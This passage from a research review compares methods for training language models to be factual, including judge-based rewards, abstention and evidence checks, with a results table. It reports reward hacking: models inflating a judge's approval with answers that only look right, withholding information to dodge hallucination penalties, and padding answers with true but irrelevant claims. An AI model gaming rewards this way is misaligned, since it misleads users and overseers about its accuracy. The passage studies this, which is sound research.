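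These examples also had to suit the model being trained. Gemma 2 2B abstained on about a quarter of the questions after training on its own examples, but on only 4% after training on examples from a Qwen model. Checking one model's uncertainty may therefore reveal little about another's.

The table compares this method with Zhou's experiments and with *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (2025), which rewarded a model only if its output passed a check against retrieved evidence.

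| Training signal | Did the method include abstaining? | Did outside truth enter? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhou: the judge's approval of an answer | No | No | More approval, same accuracy |
| Zhou: a match with the judge's independent answer | No | No | No inflation, same accuracy |
| Zhou: a match with the answer key | No | Yes, during training | No inflation, slightly higher accuracy |
| VeriFY: examples of checks that reached the right decision | Yes | Yes, during training | Fewer wrong answers, slightly fewer correct ones |
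| *Train for Truth*: a check against retrieved evidence | Yes | Yes, during training | Fewer factual errors |

Only Zhou's experiments isolate the effect of the training signal, because they changed only the reward. They suggest that a signal independent of the answer under review is enough to prevent inflation, though using the answer key also improved accuracy slightly. The option to abstain matters for a different reason: it gives a model an honest alternative when it doesn't know the fact. Without that option, the model can satisfy a judge only with an answer that looks right.

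Training can sometimes reduce a model's factual errors without an outside source of truth. *Fine-tuning Language Models for Factuality* (2023) compared training on checks against a knowledge base with training on the model's own confidence, and both reduced factual errors. Training on confidence can work only when the model is less confident in its false claims than in its true ones.

Outside evidence doesn't prevent a model from exploiting the reward either. *Enhancing Reliability across Short and Long-Form QA via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) found that models avoided penalties for hallucination by putting less information in their answers. *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (2026) reran several training methods and found that a model rewarded for supported claims learned to add true but irrelevant ones. That method raised accuracy on SimpleQA from 3.4% to 5.2%, while accuracy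 was 3.2% with three of the other methods.
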